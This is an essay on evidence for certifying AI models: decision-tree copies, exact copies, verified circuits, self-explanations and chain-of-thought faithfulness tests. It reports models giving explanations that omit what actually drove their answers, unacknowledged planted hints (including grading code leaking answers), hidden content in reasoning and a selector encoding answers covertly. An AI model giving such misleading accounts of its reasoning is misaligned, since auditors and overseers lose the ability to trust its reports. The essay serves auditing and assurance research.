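A copy can have high fidelity and still understate the gap in approval rates between two groups. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants from each group and approves 600 from group A and 400 from group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. A copy makes the same decisions, except that it refuses 50 of the people the bank approved in group A and approves 50 of those the bank refused in group B. The copy's gap is 10 points, but its fidelity is 95%, because it disagrees with the bank on only 100 of the 2,000 applicants.

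*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) reports similar results on real data. On four datasets, simple copies had less than half the unfairness of the original models, with fidelity above 92%, 96%, 81% (COMPAS) and 90%. A certifier can detect such a copy by listing its disagreements with the original for each group, or by training a separate copy. Measuring the approval gap on the bank's own model is simpler still and requires no copy.

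### Trees that software can check

A policy is a model that chooses a series of actions, such as the moves in a game or the path of a drone. Proving that a neural network policy never does something dangerous is usually very slow, but existing software can check a decision tree quickly because the tree is a set of simple comparisons. Bastani and colleagues proposed distilling the network into a tree and proving properties of the tree.

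Their method, VIPER, deals with a problem that arises in games but not with letters. A single move that differs from the teacher's leads to positions the teacher would never have reached, so the copy has no training data for them. VIPER first fits a tree to the teacher's games. It then runs the tree, records what the teacher would have done in each position the tree reached, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree. VIPER also favours training examples from positions where the worst available move would be very damaging, which addresses the problem of the corridor game. For the video game Pong, it produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score. An older method that doesn't favour such positions needed 7,967 nodes.

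Bastani and colleagues also tried a simplified Pong, in which the ball bounces off the walls and the player only has to keep it from passing the paddle. A tree with 31 nodes matched the network's perfect average score over 50 games. But a solver, a program that searches for any case that breaks a rule, found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The network did not have this fault, though nobody could rule out other faults in it. They added one node at the top of the tree, ran the solver again and proved that the tree never loses.

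This is a very good result for the tree but much weaker evidence about the network, because the fault existed only in the tree and the repair deliberately made the tree different from the network.

### Verifying a team of drones

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) applies the idea to simulated drones that send each other messages. *MAVIPER* (2022) had already extended VIPER to teams, but without the messages or the full chain of verification. Five drones move around a 20-by-20 grid and try to reach three fixed targets within 200 steps. At each step, a drone moves one square or stays still, and sends one of 128 possible messages to nearby drones.

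Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 decisions from 1,000 episodes and fitted a tree for each drone. The trees reproduced only 78.2% of the network's decisions from the 14 numbers that a drone observes. Fidelity rose to 97.9% on held-out decisions after the researchers designed 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of different messages received. These features describe the network's behavior in the researchers' terms, but the network doesn't receive them as inputs.

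The type of message also affected fidelity. Two other designs, in which drones exchange lists of continuous numbers, completed the task about as often, but their trees had a fidelity of only 84.7% and 86.3%. A developer who expects to need a transparent copy can choose a design that is easier to copy.

Next, Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into input for PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events. Five drones together have too many possible states to analyse, so Farooq and Iqbal analysed them in pairs. The chance that any two drones collide is at most the sum of the chances for the ten pairs, which was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. The trees met all five safety requirements and 16 of the 18 requirements overall. They failed a requirement to reach all three targets in at least half of the episodes, reaching them in 43.8%, and another about dividing the work between drones.

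### From the tree to the network

The drones run the network rather than the trees, and a fidelity of 97.9% means that the two choose different actions about twice in 100 decisions. Over 200 steps, that is about four disagreements for each drone. If the disagreements were independent, nearly 99% of full-length episodes would contain at least one.

Farooq and Iqbal state what the proof guarantees about the network in the worst case:

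chance of a collision with the network ≤ chance with the tree + H × ε

Here H is the number of steps and ε is the share of decisions on which the tree and the network differ. With Farooq and Iqbal's figures, the right-hand side is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing, as they acknowledge. To keep the right-hand side below 1%, the tree would have to differ from the network on no more than about one in 29,000 decisions. They measured fidelity on 20,000 decisions, which is too few to establish such a rate.

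They therefore ran the original network in simulation for 10,000 episodes, and it had a collision in 0.2% of them (±0.09 percentage points). It also did slightly better than the trees on the two other safety requirements they compared. Most disagreements between network and tree occurred in crowded areas, but only 7% occurred with another drone within two squares. That low share is a good reason to expect similar collision figures, and a better one than the average fidelity.

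The simulation alone supports the claim that the network's collision rate is below 1%. The tree adds a search through the states of a simplified model, which can reveal rare problems and show which rules lead to them. A certifier should record the simulation as evidence about the network and the proof as evidence about the simplified model. Both assume that the drones start in random positions, so neither covers a launch from one crowded corner.

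The proof doesn't cover the trees exactly, either. The translation assumes that a drone sometimes departs from its tree at random, and it replaces the drones outside each pair with statistics from 1,000 recorded episodes. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that this could shift each pair's figure by up to 0.08 points. For seven drones, which form 21 pairs, they add this up to 1.68 points. That alone exceeds the 1% limit, although they say the total would still be well below it. Even for five drones, which form ten pairs, the errors plus the original 0.3% would make 1.1%. The true error is probably much smaller, because the calculated figure for seven drones, 0.41%, was close to the 0.38% found in simulation. But this evidence again comes from simulation rather than proof.

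### Reading a tree with 1,800 nodes

Each drone's tree has about 1,800 yes-or-no questions at its internal nodes and about as many final answers. An inspector can easily follow a single decision, because no path has more than 15 questions, but understanding the whole tree is much harder. At one minute per final answer, reading the tree would take 30 hours for one drone and 150 hours for the team, and the inspector would probably have forgotten the first paths by the end.

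*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise distinguishes between looking up the rules behind a given action in VIPER's trees, which anyone can do, and working through a deep tree, which people can't do themselves. Smaller trees may sometimes be possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's are larger than their performance requires. For the drones, though, limiting the trees to 10 questions per path lowered fidelity to 91.2%, and a tree of that depth can still have 1,023 internal nodes.

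Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract the parts of a tree that lead to collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes each. These extracts seem useful for investigating a known danger, but they won't reveal a strange rule in a part of the tree that nobody thought to extract. Farooq and Iqbal also report which features appear most often, such as distance to the nearest target, which appears in 18% of the questions. This gives an engineer a rough idea of what matters. The fairest description seems to be that software can check a tree of this size, but humans can read only the extracts.

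### Copies that match on every input

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents an algorithm that converts a random forest into a single decision tree that agrees with it on every possible input, leaving no gap between copy and original. A random forest decides by a vote among many small trees. Each tree compares features with fixed thresholds, and the thresholds from all the trees divide the possible inputs into boxes. The forest gives the same answer everywhere inside a box, so a single tree that gives the forest's answer for each box is an exact copy. The algorithm finds the smallest such tree.

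The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features with five thresholds each make 6¹⁰ boxes, or about 60 million. Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case. Even checking a claimed exact match is NP-hard. They found exact copies for all six of their datasets, using forests of ten trees with at most three questions per path.

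The copies were often harder to read than the originals. The forests had 51 final answers on average, and the exact copies had 567, or 227 when the algorithm minimised that number instead of the depth. Vidal and colleagues then removed every branch that no training example reached, which cut the average to 33 and barely changed the accuracy. But the pruned copies were no longer guaranteed to match the forests on every input. Some of the removed branches covered impossible inputs, such as a pregnant man, and others covered possible inputs that were absent from the data. Certifiers worry about those unfamiliar inputs, so a developer who prunes the tree should have to show that the removed cases can't occur.

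Exact trees also exist for some neural networks. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) gives a method, but the complete tree would have far too many nodes to build, so the method constructs only the paths that the available inputs use. The resulting tree matches the network on those paths but does not cover the rest. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, are optimistic that exact methods will handle larger problems, though they still consider scale an important challenge. They note that solvers for one important class of problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s through better algorithms and hardware.

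### Solver-checked copies of small circuits

A developer can also aim for an exact copy of one small part of a model on a limited set of inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) does this for circuits, the parts of a transformer that carry out a particular task. One of the tasks is choosing whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark.

In one experiment, Somani wrote a short program as a candidate explanation of such a circuit. The program matched the circuit on every example in the dataset, a fidelity of 100%. But a solver then found a three-symbol input for which the program gave a double mark and the circuit gave a single one.

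Somani then tried a transformer the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The search for a small circuit inside the trained model repeatedly came close but failed. The best candidate for quotation marks was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. For a nearly identical task with brackets, the only circuit that was right on every prompt included all 144 attention heads, which is too large to explain much.

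So Somani rebuilt the model by removing a step that rescales the vectors, replacing two attention heads with short readable programs, and retraining only the parts that carry the programs' results to the rest of the network. The final circuit needed only one of the programs and had three connections. The solver proved that the circuit chooses the correct mark for all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that it still does so if every number in its final vector changes by up to 0.01. Running the prompts would establish the first fact but not the second, because the second covers infinitely many possible changes.

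Somani notes that the proof covers only the rebuilt model and those 1,280 prompts. The solver found an input outside the list on which the circuit fails. When Somani removed the two original heads before installing the programs, the model still chose correctly for 1,256 of the prompts, so it had another way to do the task that the three-connection circuit doesn't describe. Somani writes that "we must build the object we can verify", so a certifier can't use the proof as evidence about a model that the developer hasn't rebuilt.

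### Deploying the student

The simplest way to close the gap is to deploy the student instead of the teacher. If the trees controlled the drones, the drone proof would at least apply to the policy in use, although its other approximations would remain. Bastani and colleagues' repair to their Pong tree would fix the policy that actually plays the game. The student's fidelity to the teacher would no longer matter, because the teacher would be only a tool for producing the student, and the certifier would test the student directly.

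The student may perform worse. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that controls a simulated running robot into a tree that scored 4,014, about 4% below the network's 4,189. The tree had 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to read. Farooq and Iqbal report that their trees reach all three targets 43.8% of the time, against 48.2% for the network. Whether such losses are acceptable depends on the use. A hospital might accept slightly lower accuracy for a model it can check, provided that the loss isn't concentrated in a particular group of patients.

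The student also inherits the teacher's faults. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) uses a large language model to suggest rules for sorting records in a table, then combines them into a decision tree by statistical methods. It warns that the tree inherits any biases in the language model, and that the rules may be wrong if the model knows little about the subject. An auditor at least has some chance of seeing these faults in the tree. A developer who is ready to deploy the student should also ask whether the teacher was necessary. This question is close to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument for building readable models from the start.

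### Equal outputs from different mechanisms

Even an exact copy shows only the rule that relates inputs to outputs. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, construct two small networks that give the same output for every input. Information circulates among the units in one network and passes along a chain in the other. No number of input-output tests can distinguish them, and a student trained on those outputs would be the same for both. Recording a single unit inside the network, however, gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials.

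The same thing happens in models not designed as puzzles. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random starting values. In one run, a single attention head was enough to carry the answer to a simple task, while another run needed five. The two models had almost the same accuracy, at 99% and 97%. Decision trees fitted to the two models might look identical.

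This doesn't matter for the hospital's claim about addresses. If a tree matches the model on every letter and never uses the address, the address has no effect on the model's output, whatever happens inside the model. It does matter for letters unlike any the developer tested, because two models that agree on every tested letter may disagree on new ones, and the tree wouldn't show it. He et al. show that developers can establish narrow claims about the mechanism by changing parts of the network. They established 220 of 223 claims about which attention heads carry out a task, in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters.

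### How far distillation reaches for language models

Gao and colleagues' rules are among the most direct attempts to copy language models in readable form, and they work for a narrow task. The researchers had already trained each model for the single task of choosing a label for a text. The main models were small, with 0.8 billion parameters each, and a single variable was enough to reproduce 76.7% of their decisions on average.

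The rules are also easy to misread, because variables with names such as "amazing", "bad" and "worse" stand for activity inside the model, not for words in the text. In one example, both "amazing" and "worse" were active although the text contained neither word, and the model labelled it negative. Rules based on the actual words in the text would be easier to understand, but they copied the models much less accurately. On five of the tasks, rules with 32 actual words reached 74.6% fidelity, compared with 80.4% for a single internal variable.

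To run the rules without the original model, Gao and colleagues trained a small neural network to read a text and predict which variables would be active. When they trained it on the variables alone, the system agreed with the original model on 91.1% of texts. Training it on the model's answers as well raised agreement to 93.3%, because the network made errors in the variables that pushed the rules towards the model's answer. A system like this can therefore look like a better explanation even though its stated reasons are no more accurate. Those reasons also come from a neural network that nobody can interpret.

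Copying a general chatbot is much further from being possible, because it writes text of any length on any subject and a decision tree needs a short list of answers to choose from. A developer can still copy one narrow decision, such as whether the chatbot refuses a request, and measure fidelity on the requests that matter most. In the assurance case's claim, the developer then has to name that decision, the features the copy uses and the requests used to compare the two models.

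## Reasons the model gives after its answer

Nobody can yet copy a general chatbot as a readable decision tree, but anyone can ask it why it gave an answer. The reply is easy to get and usually sounds sensible, which makes it appealing as evidence. In *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments*, Yaacoub, Assaghir and Kar (2026) propose a system in which a language model writes exam questions and explains what kind of thinking each one requires. The explanation becomes part of the question's certification record. They also warn that such explanations can be fluent yet inconsistent with the model's decisions.

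### Where these explanations come from

A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece can depend only on what comes before it. If the hospital's model writes "urgent" and then "because the patient has chest pain", the words of the explanation can't have caused the model to write "urgent". *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) distinguishes this order from a chain of thought, where the explanation comes first and can affect the answer.

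A reason written afterwards may still be true, because the model can draw on internal values it computed when it read the letter. But ordinary training doesn't compare the explanation with the computation behind the answer. A model first learns to predict text by people, which includes many explanations of their decisions, and developers then train it to give responses that people find helpful. The model therefore learns to write the kind of reason a doctor would give for marking a letter urgent, whether or not that reason led to its answer.

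Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable*. An auditor should therefore use the exact prompt the hospital uses. If the hospital doesn't normally ask for reasons, the explanations collected for the audit may come with different marks from the ones its staff see.

### Changing the input and reading the explanation

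In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova and colleagues (2023) used an automatic editor to insert words that changed a model's answer, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned them. For the worst combination of model and dataset, the editor exposed an unfaithful explanation for 46.38% of inputs. Including failures found by inserting random words raised the highest figure to 59.04%. These figures depend on how thoroughly the testers search, because an input counts as a failure only if they find an insertion that exposes it.

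This test counts only changed answers. If an inserted word lowers the probability of "urgent" from 0.95 to 0.55, the answer is still "urgent" and the test records no effect. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) instead measured the whole shift in the probabilities. On Llama 2 models, this version captured aspects of faithfulness that the older test missed.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, changed whole concepts, such as a person's age or wealth, rather than single words. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. Its explanations often cited skills and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the woman 70% of the time and again never mentioned gender.

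Their method calculates two numbers for each concept in a question. The first is how far the model's answer probabilities shift when the concept changes, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, where 0 means no shift. The second is the share of the model's explanations that cite the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across the question's concepts.

One question described two men helping with a bake sale. A rich man was checking the oven temperature, a low-income man was asking for help with the measurements, and the model had to say who was generally incompetent. These are the results for GPT-4o:

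| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

The plain correlation of these numbers is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical model also draws on the other questions. GPT-4o almost always answered that it couldn't tell, and explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help. The information about wealth had evidently made the model more cautious, probably because of safety training, but its explanations didn't mention this.

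Across 30 questions about social bias, with 50 responses to each, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. These scores are too uncertain to rank the models reliably (the range for the best score is 0.42 to 1.00). The individual failures are more useful to an auditor. In a question about a cheerleader who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other concept, but none of its explanations mentioned it. They all mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect. The models in this study reasoned before they answered, so their explanations could at least have influenced the answers, whereas a reason written afterwards cannot.

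### Predicting the model from its explanations

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that the faithfulness of models' explanations of their own answers varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. They concluded that these explanations "should not be trusted in general". In one check, they asked a model to edit an input so that its answer would change, then gave it the edited input to see whether the answer did change.

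Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this check on ten open models with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. When they asked the model to identify the key reasons for its answer before editing, the edits became smaller and fell more often on words that people had marked as evidence, but generally changed the model's answer less often. A developer who used that prompt would get explanations that look better to reviewers but describe the model less accurately.

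A model also needs little self-knowledge to succeed at this task, because anyone could guess that replacing "wonderful" with "terrible" will change how a model labels a film review.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the best recent argument in favour of models' explanations. They tested 18 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, a model reads a patient's details, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will say about another patient who differs in at most two features. The predictor guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is:

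gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove. If they raise its accuracy from 75% to 82%, the gain is 0.07 / 0.25 = 28%. Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% for predicting diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas.

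This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how models behave. It supports a claim about the model's rule for cases close to the ones tested. But 5 to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, which Mayne and colleagues define as leading all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it would avoid active measures because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men, which contradicts the rule it had stated.

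Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average gain may not be enough assurance for safety-critical uses. They also randomized whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so their figures don't isolate explanations written afterwards. The hospital's certifier would want separate results for those explanations and for urgent letters, including the share of misleading explanations.

### How Claude added two numbers

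Researchers can rarely compare a model's account of its reasoning with the reasoning itself. In one exception, published in 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, while another worked out its last digit. An estimate in the low nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

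The method the model described is a correct way to add, but it isn't the one the model had used. Anthropic suggests this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. Both methods give 95, so checking the answer couldn't have revealed the difference.

### When models can report their internal states

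Models' reports about themselves are sometimes accurate, so the addition study's finding doesn't apply to all of them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) took the pattern of internal activity that represents a known concept, inserted it into a running model, and asked the model what it noticed. Lindsey had chosen the concept, and so could check the model's report against it. Models sometimes noticed the insertion and named the concept correctly.

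VentureBeat reports that, under the best conditions, Claude identified concepts that researchers had deliberately inserted only about 20% of the time, and that models often invented further details. Models can also detect something unusual without identifying it, and then guess a common word such as "apple". If a model can miss an inserted concept, its statement that a patient's address did not influence its answer is very weak evidence.

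Mayne and colleagues tested ordinary explanations for self-knowledge. They replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped predictors more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, for example, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from another family.

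They take this as evidence that models have privileged access to facts about themselves. The advantage seems real, but it is small. An outsider's explanations provided 88 to 95% of the benefit, although the outsider knew nothing about the model except its answer. Most of the explanations' usefulness appears to come from a sensible guess about how any model would treat the case.

### Training explanations to agree with answers

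Developers can try to train a model to explain its answers better. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, calculated how much each word of a question contributed to a model's answer and how much it contributed to the model's explanation. They ranked the words by each measure and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For each answer, they generated five explanations and trained the model to prefer the one whose ranking best matched the answer's over the one whose ranking matched it worst.

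On common-sense questions, this raised the average correlation for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.18 to 0.21, with almost no change in accuracy. Training the model only to imitate the best explanations lowered the correlation to 0.11, so the gain depended on the comparison with bad explanations.

Models retrained on one set of questions and tested on another improved by about 10 to 14% relative to their original scores when they explained their own answers. When the retrained 8-billion-parameter model explained the original model's answers instead, the correlation rose on one new set and fell on the other. A developer therefore can't count on adding a specially trained explainer to a model that already has a certificate. If the developer replaces the original with the retrained model, the certifier has a new model to examine.

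The gains mostly disappeared when Admoni and colleagues measured the importance of words by a different method. LIME and a gradient-based method ranked the same explanation first out of five about 20% of the time, which is the rate expected from random rankings, although the researchers describe the two methods' rankings as agreeing moderately. It is therefore hard to say what the training improved beyond a score on one method.

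An explanation can be false even if it depends on exactly the same input words as the answer. For example, a model could write "the address played no part" when both that sentence and its answer depend heavily on the address. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) call this kind of agreement self-consistency in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*.

### Judging a rationale as an account

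*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) defends rationales without claiming that they are faithful. An official is accountable when they must explain and justify their conduct to people who can question and judge them. Those people can't observe the official's thinking, so they judge the explanation. The paper proposes judging a model's rationale in the same way. It argues that even a rationale composed after the answer reveals the model's priorities and gives auditors something to trace back to the training data.

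One study trained two versions of each of three models, one to follow rules of thumb about fairness and cheating and one to break them. The models then faced dilemmas such as whether to reveal that executives had interfered with an investigation. People sorted the models' rationales by type without knowing which version had written each one. For the Llama model trained to break the rules, 85% of rationales appealed to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. The original model's rationales mostly cited safety rules or moral principles.

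The rationales did reveal the change in training, although each percentage is based on only about 20 of them. One other language model had written all the rule-breaking training examples, which were much longer than the others, so the trained models may have partly copied a style. The prompt also mattered a great deal. When it included an instruction to be honest and fair, all of the rule-breaking Llama's sampled rationales appealed to moral principles. A rationale is evidence about a model together with its prompt, so a certificate that relies on a rationale should specify both the model and the prompt.

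Suppose the hospital's model marks a letter routine "because the symptoms have resolved". The accountability defence doesn't support a claim about which inputs mattered, because the model might have written the same sentence if it had based the mark on the address. The defence gives a little support to a claim about the model's rule. If hundreds of rationales cite resolved symptoms, an auditor has a good hypothesis to test by changing that detail. The defence doesn't support a claim about the model's reasoning, since it sets aside the process behind the action. Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they add that rationales let regulators "reconstruct a system's logic", because that would require rationales to be faithful, which their defence was meant not to assume.

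The defence does support a claim about the account itself, namely that the stated reason is permissible, fits the letter and agrees with the mark. A nurse can check all of this without knowing anything about the model. A teacher can likewise read one of Yaacoub and colleagues' exam questions and judge whether it requires the kind of thinking the model says it does. But people can question an official who gives a false account and hold them responsible, and they can't do this with a model, so the hospital would have to adopt the reason as its own and answer for it.

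Herrewijnen and colleagues also recommend treating models' explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, but say that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". This seems too strong when the reader can check the argument independently. It is right when the nurse uses the explanation to decide whether to trust the mark, because a good argument for a mark doesn't show that the model had a good reason for it. A coherent explanation isn't reassuring either, since the models trained to break the rules in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment gave the most explicit and consistent justifications.

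### Predictors that see only the selected words

A rationale made of words selected from the input can be more firmly connected to the answer. In a select-then-predict system, one part of the model, the selector, selects words from the input, and another part, the predictor, receives only those words. Developers may train the selector to copy passages that people have highlighted. Otherwise, they reward it for selecting a few neighbouring words that still allow an accurate prediction, and these may not be the words a person would highlight.

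If the predictor receives only the selected text, the rest of the letter can't affect the answer after the selection is made. An attention map doesn't guarantee that the text with low attention weights had no effect on the answer.

But the selector processes the whole letter, so it could choose "Dear" for letters it classifies as urgent and "sincerely" for those it classifies as routine, and the predictor could learn this code. The predictions would be accurate and the guarantee would hold, but a reader would learn nothing from the selected words about why a letter was urgent. In a subtler failure, the selector might choose "chest pain" from a letter if the patient lives in one district and "has resolved" from an otherwise identical letter if the patient lives in another. The address would then determine the mark without appearing in any rationale.

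Some designs don't provide the guarantee. In *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability*, Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) present CLARITY, a system that selects words, converts them into a short list of concepts and predicts from the concepts. They argue that this structure makes the explanation reflect the decision process directly. However, an encoder such as BERT processes the full text first, so a selected word's vector may already contain information from words that the system left out. An optional connection also carries the encoder's values to the final classifier, bypassing the concepts.

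Bailleux and colleagues require predictions from the selected words to be close to predictions from the full text, but no term in their training objective directly enforces this. The terms cover only accuracy, keeping selections short and continuous, and keeping concepts few and distinct. Madsen argues more generally that models designed to be interpretable often either aren't interpretable or are too constrained for general use.

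A developer can restore the guarantee by passing the plain text of the selected words to a separate predictor that receives nothing else from the letter. A certifier can confirm this in the code, then hold the selection fixed, change everything else in the letter and check that the output stays the same. The certifier should also replace the address with a different one and let the selector run normally. If the mark changes, the address has influenced it through the choice of words.

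## Reasoning written before the answer

Unlike the predictor in a select-then-predict system, a language model that writes a chain of thought computes its answer from both the reasoning text and the original question. The text can therefore help cause the answer, which a reason written afterwards can't do. But the model may also use information it never wrote down.

### Two routes to the answer

Let x be the input, c the chain of thought and a the answer. The model first draws c from P(c | x), then a from P(a | x, c). Because both steps depend on x, a fact in the input can affect the answer through the chain of thought or directly.

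The hospital's model might write that the patient has chest pain on exertion, that this suggests heart disease, and that the letter is therefore urgent. The address could have raised the probability of "urgent" in the final step without appearing anywhere in the text. It could also have affected which symptoms the model wrote about, just as it could affect a selector's choice of words.

How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning varies with the difficulty of the task. A model produces each piece of text in a single run through its layers, called a forward pass, which limits how much it can work out before it has to write something. For a long calculation, it needs to write down intermediate results and read them back. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad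 rather than a narrative. It expects the text to be most informative when the model needs it to do the task.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

An auditor can test whether the written reasoning affects the answer by changing the reasoning and keeping the question the same. Lanham and colleagues (2023) did this with Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it and paraphrasing it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that the effect of the reasoning on the answer varied substantially from task to task. A developer therefore can't use a result from maths problems to support a claim about referral letters.

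Suppose the hospital's model writes six steps of reasoning before it decides whether each letter is urgent. The auditor stops it after two steps and has it decide then. If the decision is nearly always the same as after all six steps, the last four contribute little, and the model may have settled on its answer early.

Next, the auditor changes "the pain started an hour ago" to "a year ago" in the reasoning and lets the model continue. An unchanged mark is harder to interpret here, because the model may have either ignored the altered line or corrected it to match the letter. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models often reach the same conclusion despite such changes. Reading what the model writes after the error can help show which it did.

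In the paraphrase test, the auditor rewords the reasoning without changing its meaning. If accuracy drops, the exact wording carried information that an ordinary reader would miss.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways in which reasoning text can be unfaithful, and no single test detects all of them. The model may write a justification for an answer it has already reached, which researchers mostly test for by planting a hint in the question. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, although the words don't describe that computation. This would show up if cutting the text short lowered accuracy but inserting errors had no effect. The wording may also carry hidden content, which the paraphrase test is meant to find.

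### Planting a hint in the question

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added cues to prompts to push models towards a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed authority. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention the cause. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the result as a rejection of the simplest causal picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

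The best-known figures come from an Anthropic study by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. It tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers planted six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and grading code that revealed the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. As Young reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning, which left out the hint, was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so a certifier should not treat long, careful reasoning as evidence of faithfulness.

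These admission rates are hard to measure, partly because a model may change its answer by chance. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions without any hints. Of the 52 it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. A model that reaches the hinted answer by chance hasn't used the hint, so it has nothing to admit. Anthropic's study corrected for guessing by assuming that every option was equally likely, but METR points out that a model can often rule out one or two options first.

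Anthropic originally reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged about 60% of hints given as a user's suggestion and none given as grading code, but METR found that such results depended on how it formatted the hints. Newer models also use planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. Anthropic has called the test less informative for this reason in its system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models), though *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disagrees.

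Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. Admission rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low rates for the first two models don't apply to reasoning models in general. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Rates also varied with the kind of hint. They were 53.9% for a user's suggestion and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency.

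The scoring method can change these figures considerably. Young compared three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A developer who reports an admission rate should therefore also report who or what decided which passages counted as admissions.

Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. To an auditor who tested only harmful hints, it would have appeared to acknowledge nearly all hints.

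Planted hints are artificial, but unfaithful reasoning also occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then yes again when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful in this study, but not entirely.

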